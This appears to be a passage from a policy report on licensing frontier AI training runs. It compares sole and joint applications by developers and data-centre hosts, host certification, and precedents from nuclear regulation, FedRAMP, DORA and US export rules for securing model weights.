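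Suppose Host B's cluster fills four halls that need staff day and night. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five employees, so keeping two people in each hall would require 40 at the top level. The draft does not define "the organization". If it means Host B, then Host B could approve 40 of its own technicians. If it means Developer A, all 60 of Host B's repair technicians might count as vendors who need escorts.

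Screening is also hard to share. The draft calls for repeat checks every 13 months at the top level and every 18 months at the lowest. Most people would have no new check during a 90-day run, so the reviewer should look at the date and depth of each person's last check. Developer A may have no right to see the full results, so a list of dates, levels and outcomes is more realistic evidence.

NIST's control on insider threats calls for a team that combines technical information with personnel records, because some insiders show signs of trouble at work before they act. In a hosted run, each company holds only part of this information. Host B may know that a technician has quarrelled with a manager, while Developer A may know that a server the technician repaired has made three unusual requests for a key. The matrix should name a contact at each company and require each company to notify the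 other within a fixed time, such as one hour, when someone's access should stop. The notice doesn't need to include the person's private records.

Developer A can enforce dual authorisation with its key service, and the draft requires at least one top-level custodian to take part in any operation on the weights. But the organisation decides which commands need two people, and Developer A's list might include exports and key changes while omitting Host B's commands to its management plane. An order to install new firmware on 12,500 servers should therefore have its own row, with Host B as the owner.

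**Chips.** Chip authentication and key storage depend on a third company, the chip manufacturer, which builds both into the hardware. The draft advises organisations to press for such features while the chip is still being designed. In the example run, Host B buys the chips, so Developer A may have no contract with the manufacturer. Developer A can refuse to send its key to a chip that fails a check, but it can't make the manufacturer fix the chip. A reviewer should ask Host B which security features its purchase contract guarantees.

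The entry for key storage is "possibly nobody" because a thief who extracts a chip's identity key may be able to use the copy without setting off any alarm. It is better for the applicant to admit this than to name a company that couldn't notice the theft. The reviewer can then ask which other controls would limit the damage, such as a list of registered chips or a cap on outbound traffic.

The row for authorised code also needs care because it affects both companies. The draft bans interactive programming where the weights are in use and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs. These rules also cover Host B's repair tools, so either Developer A has to approve each tool, or the server must lose its access to the weights before a technician runs one.

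Acceptance tests check that the computer around an AI chip cannot read its protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft calls for testing a sample but doesn't give its size. If 1 per cent of the chips are faulty, a random sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty chip, because the chance that all 299 are sound is 0.99 to the power of 299, or about 5 per cent. If only one chip among 100,000 has been sabotaged, the same sample has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Testing a sample is therefore a good way to find bad batches and wrong settings but is unlikely to find one planted chip. NIST's wording also covers modifications and updates, so the row should include the replacement chips that Host B fits during the run.

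**Building and suppliers.** Shielded racks block the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a skilled spy could use to recover information. The draft calls for a reduction of 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. It is still unclear whether every rack needs the full reduction. Host B has to install the racks, but Developer A needs them, so the contract should specify who pays and who repeats the measurements. Repeat measurements matter because a technician who damages a door seal could undo the protection without affecting the computers.

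NIST's control on subcontractors requires the main contractor to put the same security controls into its subcontracts. The draft extends the checks to suppliers several steps away. Only Host B can impose these requirements on its repair firm and disposal company, because Developer A has no contract with them. If Host B leases its data halls, its landlord also needs an entry, even though a lease may not look like a security contract.

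### Four common defects

A reviewer should ask Developer A and Host B to complete the matrix separately before they agree on a joint version. In a joint version, the companies can hide a disagreement by marking a control "shared". The examples below are invented.

| Defect | Sign in the matrix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the control | A known route to the weights has no row in either version | Crash reports containing fragments of weights go to a diagnostic server that neither company listed |
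| Each company thinks the other runs it | Developer A names Host B, and Host B names Developer A | Host B records management plane commands and expects Developer A to review them, while Developer A assumes that Host B does |
| A host control works only if the customer configures it | The host is the only company named, and there is no entry for the customer's setting | Host C can record every attempt to open a backup, but Developer A has not switched this on |
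| A subcontractor is missing | The evidence carries the name of a company that appears nowhere else | An unlisted firm signs the certificate of destruction for a disk |

Comparing the two versions immediately reveals the second defect but not the first, because both companies have left out the same thing. To find the first, the reviewer needs the earlier table of who can read, alter or block the weights. The table has 33 entries, covering three kinds of access at each of eleven layers. Each entry that describes a route to the weights should have at least one corresponding row in the responsibility matrix, or a written reason why there is none.

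A missing customer setting is harder to spot because the host's part of the control may work perfectly. The Cloud Security Alliance warns its auditors that software developers often accept default settings. The solution is to split the row so that Host C is responsible for providing the ability to record access and Developer A is responsible for switching it on. The evidence is the current setting in Developer A's account, which a general security certificate from Host C would not show.

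A reviewer can find missing subcontractors by comparing the matrix with records that the companies keep for other reasons, such as entry badges, repair invoices and delivery records, which show who comes to the site. These would miss people who work remotely, so Host B should also list every account on the management plane and the employer of the person who uses it. Such a list could have revealed Microsoft's use of engineers in China on US defence systems, but only if it also covered people who prepare commands for someone else to enter.

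## Choose between a sole applicant and joint applicants

A responsibility matrix can assign a control to Host B, but Host B answers to the licensing body only if the licence binds it. If Developer A is the sole applicant, it answers for every control in the matrix, including those Host B operates, and it can hold Host B to them only through their contract. If Host B signs as a co-applicant, the licensing body can inspect it, give it orders and penalise it directly. American regulators have used versions of both arrangements, though never for AI training.

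### When the developer applies alone

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds a single applicant responsible for quality assurance, the planned checks that give confidence in a plant's safety equipment. Under Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 (as reprinted by CustomsMobile), an applicant may delegate all or part of this work to contractors, agents or consultants, "but shall retain responsibility" for the programme. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, has nearly the same rule for storing spent nuclear fuel.

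The NRC's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements* requires an applicant that delegates major parts of its programme to describe what it has delegated and how it will keep overall control. The description must cover how closely the applicant's managers supervise the work, their position in the organisation, their qualifications, and how the applicant decided how many it needed. A licensing body could ask Developer A for the same details. If Developer A employs three people to supervise the security of 12,500 servers at Host B, it is formally responsible for that security but has no real control over it.

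The supervisors also need the power to intervene. In slides on Fermi 3, a reactor planned for Michigan, the NRC gives the example of quality staff and inspectors who can stop any work that departs from approved procedures or might endanger safety. Developer A could halt a firmware update already halfway through the cluster only if its contract with Host B gave it that right.

The US Department of Defense applies a similar idea to computer security in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. At the scheme's second level, a contractor has to meet 110 security requirements, and it may rely on an outside IT or security company for some of them. If that company handles the protected information, or security data such as passwords and logs, the assessor examines its services as part of the contractor's own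 assessment, and the contractor must have a responsibility matrix that covers them. The outside company doesn't need its own CMMC certificate. Cloud companies that hold the protected information have to meet FedRAMP's Moderate standard or its equivalent. In both cases the contractor remains the certified party, and one of its senior officials must affirm every year that it still complies.

A sole application for a training run could work the same way, with reviewers checking each control at whichever company operates it. But the assessor depends on the outside company's cooperation. A defence contractor whose provider refuses to cooperate can look for another, whereas Developer A could not easily find another 100,000 chips.

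The best-known penalty on a cloud customer is the $80 million fine that Capital One received in August 2020 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In 2019 an attacker had taken data on more than 106 million people from the bank's systems on AWS. The attacker had once worked for AWS, but got in through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured. The fine was the first significant penalty on a bank in connection with a data breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020).

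The OCC (2020) fined Capital One for not assessing the risks effectively before it moved significant operations to the public cloud, and for not correcting the deficiencies in time. Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined 80m for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020) adds that the failings included the design of some network security controls. The OCC fined no other company, and it credited the bank for notifying customers and repairing the damage.

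The Capital One case shows that a regulator can hold a customer to account for how it moves to a host and sets up its systems there. It is weaker evidence that a regulator would punish a customer for the host's own mistakes, because the OCC named only Capital One's failings. The penalty also came late, about five years after the move, which Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020) dates to around 2015. CIO Dive reported that a parallel Federal Reserve order gave the bank's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management, and a training run could finish in that time. A licensing body would do better to require the risk assessment with the application, before any weights reach the host.

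### What the hosting contract needs

In a sole application, the reviewer relies on the contract to bind the host. The terms below are an invented checklist, with weak versions that an applicant might offer instead.

| Term | What the contract should provide | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Audit access | Developer A and an independent auditor can inspect the halls, the management plane and its logs at short notice | Host B sends a summary of its own yearly audit |
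| Staff vetting | Host B screens everyone with physical or remote access to an agreed standard, and supplies dates and outcomes | Host B carries out its usual hiring checks |
| Notice of change | Host B gives warning before it changes firmware, network rules, staff locations or its own ownership, so that Developer A can object or remove the weights | Host B reports changes afterwards, or only those it considers significant |
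| Subcontractors | Host B names every firm with access, imposes the same duties on each and asks before adding another | Host B accepts responsibility for firms it does not name |
| Assistance to reviewers | The licensing body can enter the site, interview staff, copy records and put questions to Host B directly | Host B answers reasonable requests through Developer A |

Assistance to reviewers is the hardest term to enforce because the licensing body is not a party to the contract. If Host B turned an inspector away, Developer A would have to complain on the inspector's behalf, and Developer A might hesitate to quarrel with the company running its machines. Some legal systems let a contract give an outsider the right to enforce a clause, and a reviewer could ask for that right. The terms should also stay in force after the rental ends, until Host B has deleted or returned every copy of the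 weights.

The usual remedies for a broken contract don't suit this problem. Developer A could sue for damages, which a contract may cap, but money won't make stolen weights secret again. It could end the agreement, but then it would have to stop the run or move it. Withholding the decryption key would be faster and would keep Host B's servers from loading another checkpoint, but servers already running would still have the weights in memory. A reviewer should ask which of these steps Developer A would take for each kind of breach, and whether it could bear the consequences of doing so in the middle of a run.

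### The Marble Hill decision

By contrast, an NRC appeal board decided in 1978 that co-owners of a nuclear plant had to be co-applicants. Public Service Company of Indiana had applied to build two reactors at Marble Hill, in southern Indiana. On 1 February 1978, while the application was pending, Wabash Valley Power Association agreed to take a 17 per cent share of the plant, according to an NRC record of its ownership. The NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Construction Permits* accordingly names both companies.

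The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence to acquire, possess, use or transfer a reactor, among other things. After Marble Hill, owning even a small share also required a licence, so a co-owner could no longer leave the application to the company that would run the plant. Malsch (1999), in *The Purchase of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants by Foreign Entities*, objected that the Act does not specifically require a licence to own a reactor. Congress used the word "own" in the section on special nuclear material, such as plutonium, which suggests that it could have done the same for reactors if it had meant to.

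The decision is easier to defend by its consequences. Because every owner holds a licence, the NRC can check each one's finances and nationality and can order any of them to comply. The NRC's *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997) cites Marble Hill to support treating all co-owners as responsible for meeting the terms of their licences, even if they have no authority to operate the plant. A law on training licences can avoid Malsch's objection by stating explicitly which companies have to sign.

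Owners responsible to the regulator did not all do the same work. According to Malsch, some NRC licences allow a company only to own a plant. Such a company pays its share of the costs and receives its share of the electricity, while a separate licensee possesses and operates the reactor. The owner normally has no unescorted access to sensitive areas.

Adding a second company to a licence doesn't guarantee that it will pay attention, because the operator can also handle the paperwork. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had eleven co-owners in 1999, and its licensed operator applied to the NRC on behalf of one that wanted to transfer its share. At Marble Hill, the minority owner was so little involved in the correspondence that Shields (1981), a senior vice president at the lead company, had to ask the NRC to start sending it copies.

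### Landlords that own the machines but not the model

Like a nuclear co-owner, Host B owns expensive equipment that the licensed activity requires and leaves the daily work to another company. But the co-owners in Marble Hill owned part of what the NRC was licensing. A training licence would cover the run and the model it produces, and Host B, which receives rent, owns neither.

A company licensed only to own a reactor has a share of the plant but normally can't enter its sensitive areas. Host B, by contrast, can reach the machines that hold the model even though it has no share of the model. Ownership is therefore a poor reason to make Host B sign the application, and physical possession is a much better one.

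The NRC draws a similar line for lenders. Malsch explains that a bank can hold a mortgage on a reactor without a licence but must get one before taking possession. A training licence could apply the same possession test to every company involved in a training run. A bank that had financed Host B's chips would need to sign only if it seized them. A property firm that owned the building would not need to sign if it had no keys to the halls, but it might if its guards controlled the doors. Host B would have to sign at the start because the weights would be on its equipment from the first day.

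### Bargaining power and delay

A sole application works best when the developer has more bargaining power than the host. A company that rents 100,000 chips may be the host's largest customer and can probably insist on inspections. A small developer that rents from a hyperscaler is more likely to receive standard terms. The licensing body can narrow this difference by publishing compulsory minimum terms for contracts between hosts and developers that need a licence, although a host could still decline the business.

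A joint application gives the host a veto, because the run cannot begin without its signature. Suppose Host B charges $2 per chip per hour and rent is payable as soon as the machines are ready. Each day of waiting would cost Developer A $4.8 million, and a month would cost $144 million. Host B could use that pressure to ask for a higher price or weaker inspections. To prevent this, the licensing body could require Host B to commit to signing before the rent begins.

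A co-licensee can also delay later changes to the licence. The Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas had two owners with 47 per cent each and a third with 6 per cent. In 1999 the two large owners wanted to transfer their licence to another company, and the small one petitioned the NRC for a hearing, arguing that the change would harm competition. That objection may have been sincere, but a rival host could object just to delay a competitor. A training licence could allow Host B to object only on matters that affect its own controls, and let Developer A file everything else as the lead applicant.

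### Secrecy between rivals

Host B and Developer A both build models, and each would learn something useful from the other's application. In a sole application, Host B reveals the most, because it has to show a competitor its guard rotas, firmware and staffing. In a joint application, neither company has to reveal sensitive information to the other if each sends its sensitive sections straight to the licensing body. A sole application could also let the host file confidentially, but a host that is a co-applicant would have a duty to do so.

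Host B also has to keep its hosting staff apart from its model-builders. The NRC and its predecessor have dealt with a comparable problem, because American law bars foreign-controlled companies from holding reactor licences. Malsch describes the 1973 transfer of six nuclear facilities to General Atomic, a partnership in which a subsidiary of the Anglo-Dutch group Royal Dutch/Shell held half. As a condition of approval, General Atomic had to have a separate department look after nuclear material, under a head who reported directly to the partnership's president. The president had to be an American citizen and have exclusive authority to keep the business consistent with national security.

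In a later case, the isotope producer Cintichem, whose ultimate parent was Swiss, agreed to further conditions that limited how many directors it could share with its parents and what information it could send them. It also had to tell the NRC when the parents contacted it on certain subjects. NRC staff still concluded that the law barred the transfer, because no conditions could change who ultimately owned the company. The case therefore provides useful wording for such conditions but no evidence that they would have worked.

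A joint licence could impose similar conditions on Host B, such as requiring it to send the licensing body a copy of any request from the model-builders for data about the run. Developer A could put the same conditions in a contract, but it would be unlikely to discover a breach inside another company. The licensing body could at least question Host B's staff and penalise false answers.

### Liability for the other company's failures

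Joint liability worries companies most because it could make one pay for another's mistakes. Under joint and several liability, a regulator can demand a whole debt from any one of the companies responsible. In 1997, the NRC said that co-owners should normally pay in proportion to their shares, but reserved the right to impose joint and several liability in "highly unusual situations" where public safety required it.

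Eight public and cooperative power organisations asked the NRC to reconsider, and Callan (1997) sets out their objections in *Response to Request for Reconsideration or Delay of Implementation*. They had bought their shares under contracts that divided the costs, and they argued that a minority owner would find it harder to raise capital if it might have to pay for the entire plant. They also doubted that the NRC had the legal power to impose this liability. Callan, then the NRC's executive director for operations, recommended refusing the request. Six minority owners later petitioned for a rule that would limit each owner to the share in its contract and make the operator pay first for any new safety requirements.

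The NRC refused that petition too. Its *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, issued in 2000, explained that the NRC would ask an owner for more than its share only as a last resort, after remedies such as the bankruptcy courts had failed. It would spare owners with very small shares, though it declined to set a threshold. An owner that paid extra could still recover the money from the defaulting company under their contract. The NRC had used this power at Seabrook in 1988, when the largest owner went bankrupt. Two of the other owners became jointly liable for any shortfall in the money set aside for dismantling the plant while the low-power testing licence lasted.

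Another company's money can pay to dismantle a reactor, but it can't retrieve stolen model weights. Making Host B liable for a careless employee at Developer A would do little to improve security, because Host B has no say over Developer A's staff. Each company should therefore be liable for the controls it owns in the responsibility matrix.

The Seabrook precedent fits one situation much better. If Developer A went bankrupt during the run, Host B would be left with a cluster full of valuable weights and a customer that had stopped paying for security. Someone would still have to guard them. A joint licence could cover this with the following invented wording:

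Each applicant is accountable for the controls that the responsibility matrix assigns to it. If one applicant becomes insolvent or abandons its duties, the others must secure every copy of the weights they hold until the licensing body confirms that the copy has been deleted or removed. They may recover the cost from the applicant that failed.

A sole licence could not bind Host B in this way. Developer A's contract could include the same duty, but enforcement would fall to a bankrupt company or its creditors, who might prefer to sell the weights.

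### Hosts with many tenants, and companies with two roles

Under sole applications, a host with twenty licensed customers would have twenty contracts, each with its own audit rights. Twenty audit teams would ask about the same guards, and letting so many people into the data halls is itself a risk. Under joint applications, the host would sign twenty licences, and a fault in its management plane could put it in breach of all of them. Conditions could also conflict if one licence required a firmware update that another customer had not yet approved. Both forms therefore work better for a host with one or two large training customers. For a host with many customers, a separate host certificate may be more practical.

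When one company is both developer and host, sole and joint applications look almost the same, since the applicant is already responsible for everything. The risk is that a corporate group could put its data centres in one subsidiary and its research in another, and have only the research subsidiary apply. A licensing body could prevent this by requiring either the parent company or every subsidiary that possesses the equipment to sign.

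It could also decide who has final authority within the group. In 1999 the NRC approved the transfer of a reactor at Three Mile Island to AmerGen, whose ultimate owners included a British company. According to Malsch, the American chairman of AmerGen's management committee had the casting vote on safety and security, while the foreign side kept its influence over mainly economic decisions. A combined AI company could give its security chief similar authority over the halls where it trains models. The group's chief executive could still dismiss that person, so the licence should require the group to notify the licensing body before any dismissal.

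### Whether hosts would sign

There are serious reasons to think hosts would refuse to apply jointly. A host earns rent, but as a co-applicant it would also have to accept inspections, possible fines and some responsibility for a model it did not design. It might have to open halls that it shares with other customers to inspectors. While chips are scarce, it could instead rent the same machines to a company that runs finished models and needs no training licence. It could also build in a country with no licensing scheme. Heim and colleagues recognise this danger when they say that their own plan for regulating hosts depends on adoption by many countries.

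The nuclear owners made some of the same complaints, particularly about raising money. The NRC replied that investor-owned utilities, which borrow in much the same markets, had not raised that concern in their comments on the petition. Seabrook still had eleven co-owners more than twenty years after Marble Hill, so the duty to hold a licence did not end shared ownership. But those companies wanted the electricity from a particular plant and could not get it without a licence, whereas Host B has other customers.

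Hosts already accept legal duties that arise from what their customers do. Heim and colleagues point to laws that require hosts to report child abuse material and to European rules on how they protect personal data. Those laws apply to every host, and no host can escape them by turning down a contract, whereas a host would choose whether to sign a training licence for each run.

Nobody has yet asked a host to sign such a licence, so any forecast of how hosts would respond is partly a guess. Hosts would probably refuse unlimited liability for a developer's mistakes. They have less reason to refuse duties limited to their own buildings, staff and management plane, since a demanding customer would put most of those duties in the contract anyway. The licensing body should decide which hosts have to sign before negotiations begin. If it accepted a sole application whenever a host declined to join,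 the hosts least willing to accept inspection would avoid it.

### What changes for Host B and Host C

The table compares the two forms for Host B in the example run.

| Question | Developer A applies alone | Host B signs as co-applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of Host B's duties | Its contract with Developer A | The licence, for the controls that Host B owns |
| Inspection | Only as far as the contract allows | The licensing body can enter and question staff directly |
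| Breach by Host B | The licensing body can suspend the run, and Developer A can sue or withhold the key | The licensing body can also fine Host B or order it to correct the fault |
| Host B's subcontractors | Developer A answers for them through two layers of contract | Host B answers for them itself |
| Failure of Developer A | Host B's duties may depend on a bankrupt company | Host B must guard the weights until their deletion or removal |

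Host B should sign. It possesses the equipment, runs the management plane and builds competing models, so Developer A can neither replace its work nor supervise its executives. Signing would give investigators a legal right to enter and make Host B directly liable to penalties, though it would not prevent a theft ordered by Host B's chief executive. Host B could then delegate work as a nuclear applicant does. Its repair contractor, which has 25 technicians on the site, would not need to sign, but Host B would remain responsible for the contractor and its technicians.

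Host C can stay outside the licence if Developer A encrypts the backups before sending them and keeps the keys. Developer A could then take responsibility for the files through a storage contract with the five terms above. The contract should also cover deletion and attempts to copy the files.

If Developer A uses Host C's own key service, or begins testing checkpoints on Host C's machines without confidential computing, Host C would be in much the same position as Host B. It should then sign as a joint applicant before the first readable copy arrives.

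## Certify hosts separately from the runs they carry

A host certificate would let a licensing body examine a host's guards, disk shredders and administrator accounts once instead of for every licence. The host would apply for the certificate itself, before any particular run, and developers would cite it in their licence applications. No government issues such a certificate for AI training, but regulators of government cloud services, banks and nuclear plants all have ways to deal with a supplier or a site separately from the customers that depend on it.

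### What a certificate would cover

A certificate has to be narrow enough for a reviewer to tell whether it applies to a given cluster. "Host B meets SL3" would be too broad, because Host B may have old and new halls and several kinds of customer. For example, a certificate for Host B might cover four named halls, one generation of AI chip, one management plane, the staff who work on them, and bare metal with one tenant per hall. If Host B moved part of Developer A's run to a fifth hall, the certificate wouldn't apply there.

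| Part | Settled by the certificate | Left for each run's application |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Guards, cameras, disposal of disks and network routes out of the building | The halls and racks in the run, and any locks or cameras the developer adds |
| Chip generation | Firmware, attestation and resistance to tampering, tested on samples | Serial numbers of the chips in the run, and the developer's checks on them |
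| Management plane | Who can administer servers, and how the host approves and records commands | Settings the customer must choose, and commands that need its consent |
| Staff | Vetting, remote workers and the insider threat programme | People the host adds for this run, and conflicts of interest |
| Type of tenancy | The barriers between tenants | The other tenants on site, and where the developer keeps its keys |

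The application for each run would still cover the developer's own staff, code, keys and approval rules. The licensing body would also decide for each run whether the host's certified level is high enough for the model.

An independent laboratory could do the testing. The host would pay, but the licensing body should choose the laboratory, because a tester that depends on the host for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. At SL4, the licensing body would probably also want a government team to try to break in.

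The parts of a certificate need different lifetimes. Buildings change slowly, so the site approval might last three years. The management plane might need a new test every year, and the approval of a chip generation should end when the host installs a different generation. For a 90-day run, every part would have to stay valid until the host had deleted or returned the last readable copy of the weights.

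### FedRAMP's reusable approvals

FedRAMP has approved cloud services for US government agencies since 2011. A cloud company hires an independent, FedRAMP-recognised assessor to test the service against NIST controls. Agencies can then reuse the results. Under a 2022 law, an agency must presume that the assessment is adequate unless it can show a need for more.

Each agency still has to judge whether a FedRAMP-approved service suits its own data. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* corrects the common belief that approval was "a blanket risk acceptance" for the whole government. A training licence could divide responsibility the same way. A reviewer would presume that Host B's certificate was sound and give reasons for any retest, but would still decide whether the developer should train this model at that site.

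FedRAMP used to sort services into Low, Moderate and High impact levels, according to the harm a breach would cause. Its Consolidated Rules for 2026 replace these levels with Classes A to D. Mondaq's *FedRAMP solicits public comment on overhaul to incident communications procedures* equates Class C with Moderate and Class D with High. None of these classes translates into a RAND level, because RAND's levels depend on which attackers a system can withstand rather than on harm. A High service holds data whose loss would be severe, but its approval doesn't mean it could keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

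The new rules also bring a reform called 20x into general use. It is meant to have cloud companies demonstrate their security through measurable evidence that agencies can reuse, and to rely less on long written plans. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. FedRAMP opened applications for Class A on 3 August and for Classes B and C on 31 August. Class D, the class closest to what frontier weights need, was still awaiting its own pilot in June, and FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*, which runs to June 2027, lists no opening date for it.

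The older route, Rev5, closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, but existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028. A developer that cites a host's FedRAMP approval should therefore say which route the host took and which version of the rules the assessor applied.

Cloud companies also have to meet continuing requirements to stay certified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes quarterly reports, notices of significant changes, and a deadline as short as 15 minutes for reporting some security incidents. The short deadline would suit a training run better than the quarterly reports, since a theft could take less than an hour.

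A recent FedRAMP change makes the certificate less informative for a licensing body. NIST leaves blanks in many of its controls, such as the number of hours a company has to close a departing employee's account. FedRAMP used to fill in many of them, but it has removed most of its values and now expects cloud companies to choose their own and compete on quality. Two hosts could therefore hold the same class of certificate with very different limits. A licensing body would need to set the values that matter for weight security, or at least print the host's choices on the certificate.

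### DORA's direct oversight of suppliers

European banks depended heavily on a few technology companies, which financial regulators could supervise mainly through the banks' contracts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, lets the three European Supervisory Authorities for finance oversee critical suppliers directly.

The authorities designated the first 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with data centre operators. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system,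 the functions it supports and how easily its customers could replace it. Suppliers could object before the decision became final. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, says the authorities will review the list every year.

Designation under DORA gives a supplier a lead overseer, which is one of the three authorities. It doesn't give the supplier a certificate or mean that its security is good. The lead overseer can demand documents, open investigations, inspect premises and issue recommendations. It can penalise a supplier that obstructs this work by up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, each day for up to six months, which comes to a maximum of about half a per cent of a year's turnover.

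The recommendations themselves carry less force, because a supplier can refuse to follow one if it explains why. National regulators can then put pressure on the banks and, as a last resort, make them suspend or end their use of the supplier's service. Banks stay fully responsible for their own compliance, however closely the authorities watch their suppliers.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works. PwC Legal (2026) reports that the overseers had taken no enforcement action against a designated supplier by July 2026, and expects the real test to come when their recommendations force financial firms to rewrite contracts. The arrangement also requires more than 50 authorities from 27 countries to work together, according to Banco de España. A licensing body could adopt the right to enter a host's premises and the rule that customers stay responsible. But it should be able to give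 a host binding orders, because a developer in the middle of a run can't leave its host as easily as a bank that has several years to prepare.

### Nuclear designs and sites approved in advance

Part 52 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) regulations lets companies settle parts of an application for a new reactor before they apply for a licence to build and run the plant. A manufacturer can ask the NRC to certify a reactor design. A power company can ask for an early site permit, which settles most questions about a location, such as earthquakes, flooding and emergency planning. The licence application can then refer to both.

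A certified design assumes limits on site conditions such as ground movement and air temperature, and the applicant must show that its site stays within them. The applicant must also describe everything the design left open. Before the operator loads fuel, the NRC must find that the finished plant meets a list of acceptance criteria, which check the actual building against the approved design.

The Vogtle plant in Georgia went through the whole sequence. The NRC first certified Westinghouse's AP1000 design in 2006, issued an early site permit for two new reactors in 2009, certified an amended design in 2011 and licensed the reactors in 2012. It made the final finding for the first reactor in 2022. During those ten years, the operator obtained more than a hundred licence amendments, many because construction departed from the approved details. Early approval settled the main questions, but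 the construction still had to be checked against the approved documents.

Training sites could follow the same pattern. A chip manufacturer could get a type of rack approved, including its encryption and tamper protection. Host B could get its halls certified, and Developer A would show that the approved rack, installed in those halls, gives its model the protection it needs. A final check before training would compare serial numbers, firmware and settings with those approved, as the NRC checks a finished plant against its criteria.

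The legal protection that nuclear approvals carry would work badly for computers. While a design certification is in force, the NRC can demand changes only on limited grounds, so that investors can rely on the certification. The NRC originally certified designs for 15 years. The natural hazards a reactor faces change little in that time, but researchers may publish a new attack on a chip at any time. A host certificate should give the host a fair hearing and reasonable time to make repairs, but no right to keep using equipment that attackers can defeat.

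### The US export scheme for data centres

The US government once designed something close to a host certificate for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, created it in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Data centres in certain countries could apply to become validated end users, and exporters could then send approved centres advanced chips without a separate licence for each order. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give BIS details of their customers and security, and that the host country would have to promise to keep the technology safe.

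In January 2025, BIS added detailed security conditions in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The conditions bound the company that ran the data centre, whoever had trained the model:

- **Certified controls.** The data centre had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High and nine further NIST controls. A FedRAMP-recognised assessor had to attest to this every year, and the assessor must already have completed a certification at the High level.
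- **Dedicated storage.** The operator had to keep controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used.
- **Limits on output.** The operator had to work out how much data each interface needed to send, monitor the flow and cap it at that rate.
- **Staff and visitors.** The operator needed a vetting plan for everyone with access and a programme against insider threats. It had to exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, among others, from unescorted access.
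- **The building.** Server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

BIS also required procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Operators had to report their chips twice a year, keep records for five years and admit inspectors. BIS could revoke the status of an operator that broke the conditions.

The output rule is the most useful for a training licence, because it follows from the size of the model. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator would have to limit access to a narrow, reviewed channel. Developer A's weights take up 4 terabytes, or 32 trillion bits, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so this limit would apply to any interface faster than about 2 megabits per second. For weights compressed to 1 terabyte, the threshold would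 be about half a megabit per second.

The nightly backup in the example run needs 2.6 gigabits per second, more than a thousand times the first figure. BIS's examples of narrow channels were running a model and fine-tuning it, and copying an entire checkpoint is neither. The dedicated storage condition also had no exception for encrypted copies, so Host C might have needed separate disks for Developer A's backups. BIS seems to have had finished models in mind. Validated end users also needed BIS's permission to train the controlled models outside the United States and a short list of close allies, so the scheme would have done little for a frontier run elsewhere.

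No data centre had to meet these conditions on weights. BIS delayed them until January 2026, and on 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes companies having to judge for themselves how much risk to take while the text remained in the regulations. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule, effective 19 November 2026. The repeal ended the export control on weights, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also removed the validated end-user framework for data centres, according to Gayed's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

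The replacement concerns who uses the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply more than a threshold amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the combined performance of roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless they go to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports. BIS does not ask how well the data centre protects a customer's weights under either restriction.

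A licensing body can take good draft conditions from the episode, but no experience of applying them. The episode also shows the danger of basing a licence on another agency's scheme. If Developer A's approval had depended on Host B's validated status, an export decision made for other reasons would have removed the basis for that approval. The licence should state the security conditions itself, so that they still apply if the other agency's scheme ends.

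### When an international body could accept a national certificate

An international licensing body would struggle to keep inspectors at every large data centre, so it would probably rely on national authorities for much of the testing. Heim and colleagues note that a durable international framework would also have to address the concerns of governments outside the United States, which might object to one country setting the standards for all.

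Existing agreements on IT products suggest that governments trust each other's security certificates only within limits. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about thirty countries accept each other's certificates for products such as firewalls. The 2014 version generally limits this to the lowest two of seven assurance levels, unless the countries have agreed a detailed common specification for the product. A body that licensed frontier training would be asking governments to accept each other's certificates at the higher levels.

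It could reasonably accept a national certificate if:

- the national authority tested for theft of weights by a stated class of attacker;
- the international body can read the full test report, including the exceptions;
- its inspectors can make spot checks without asking permission each time;
- it learns of incidents and changes as soon as the national authority does;
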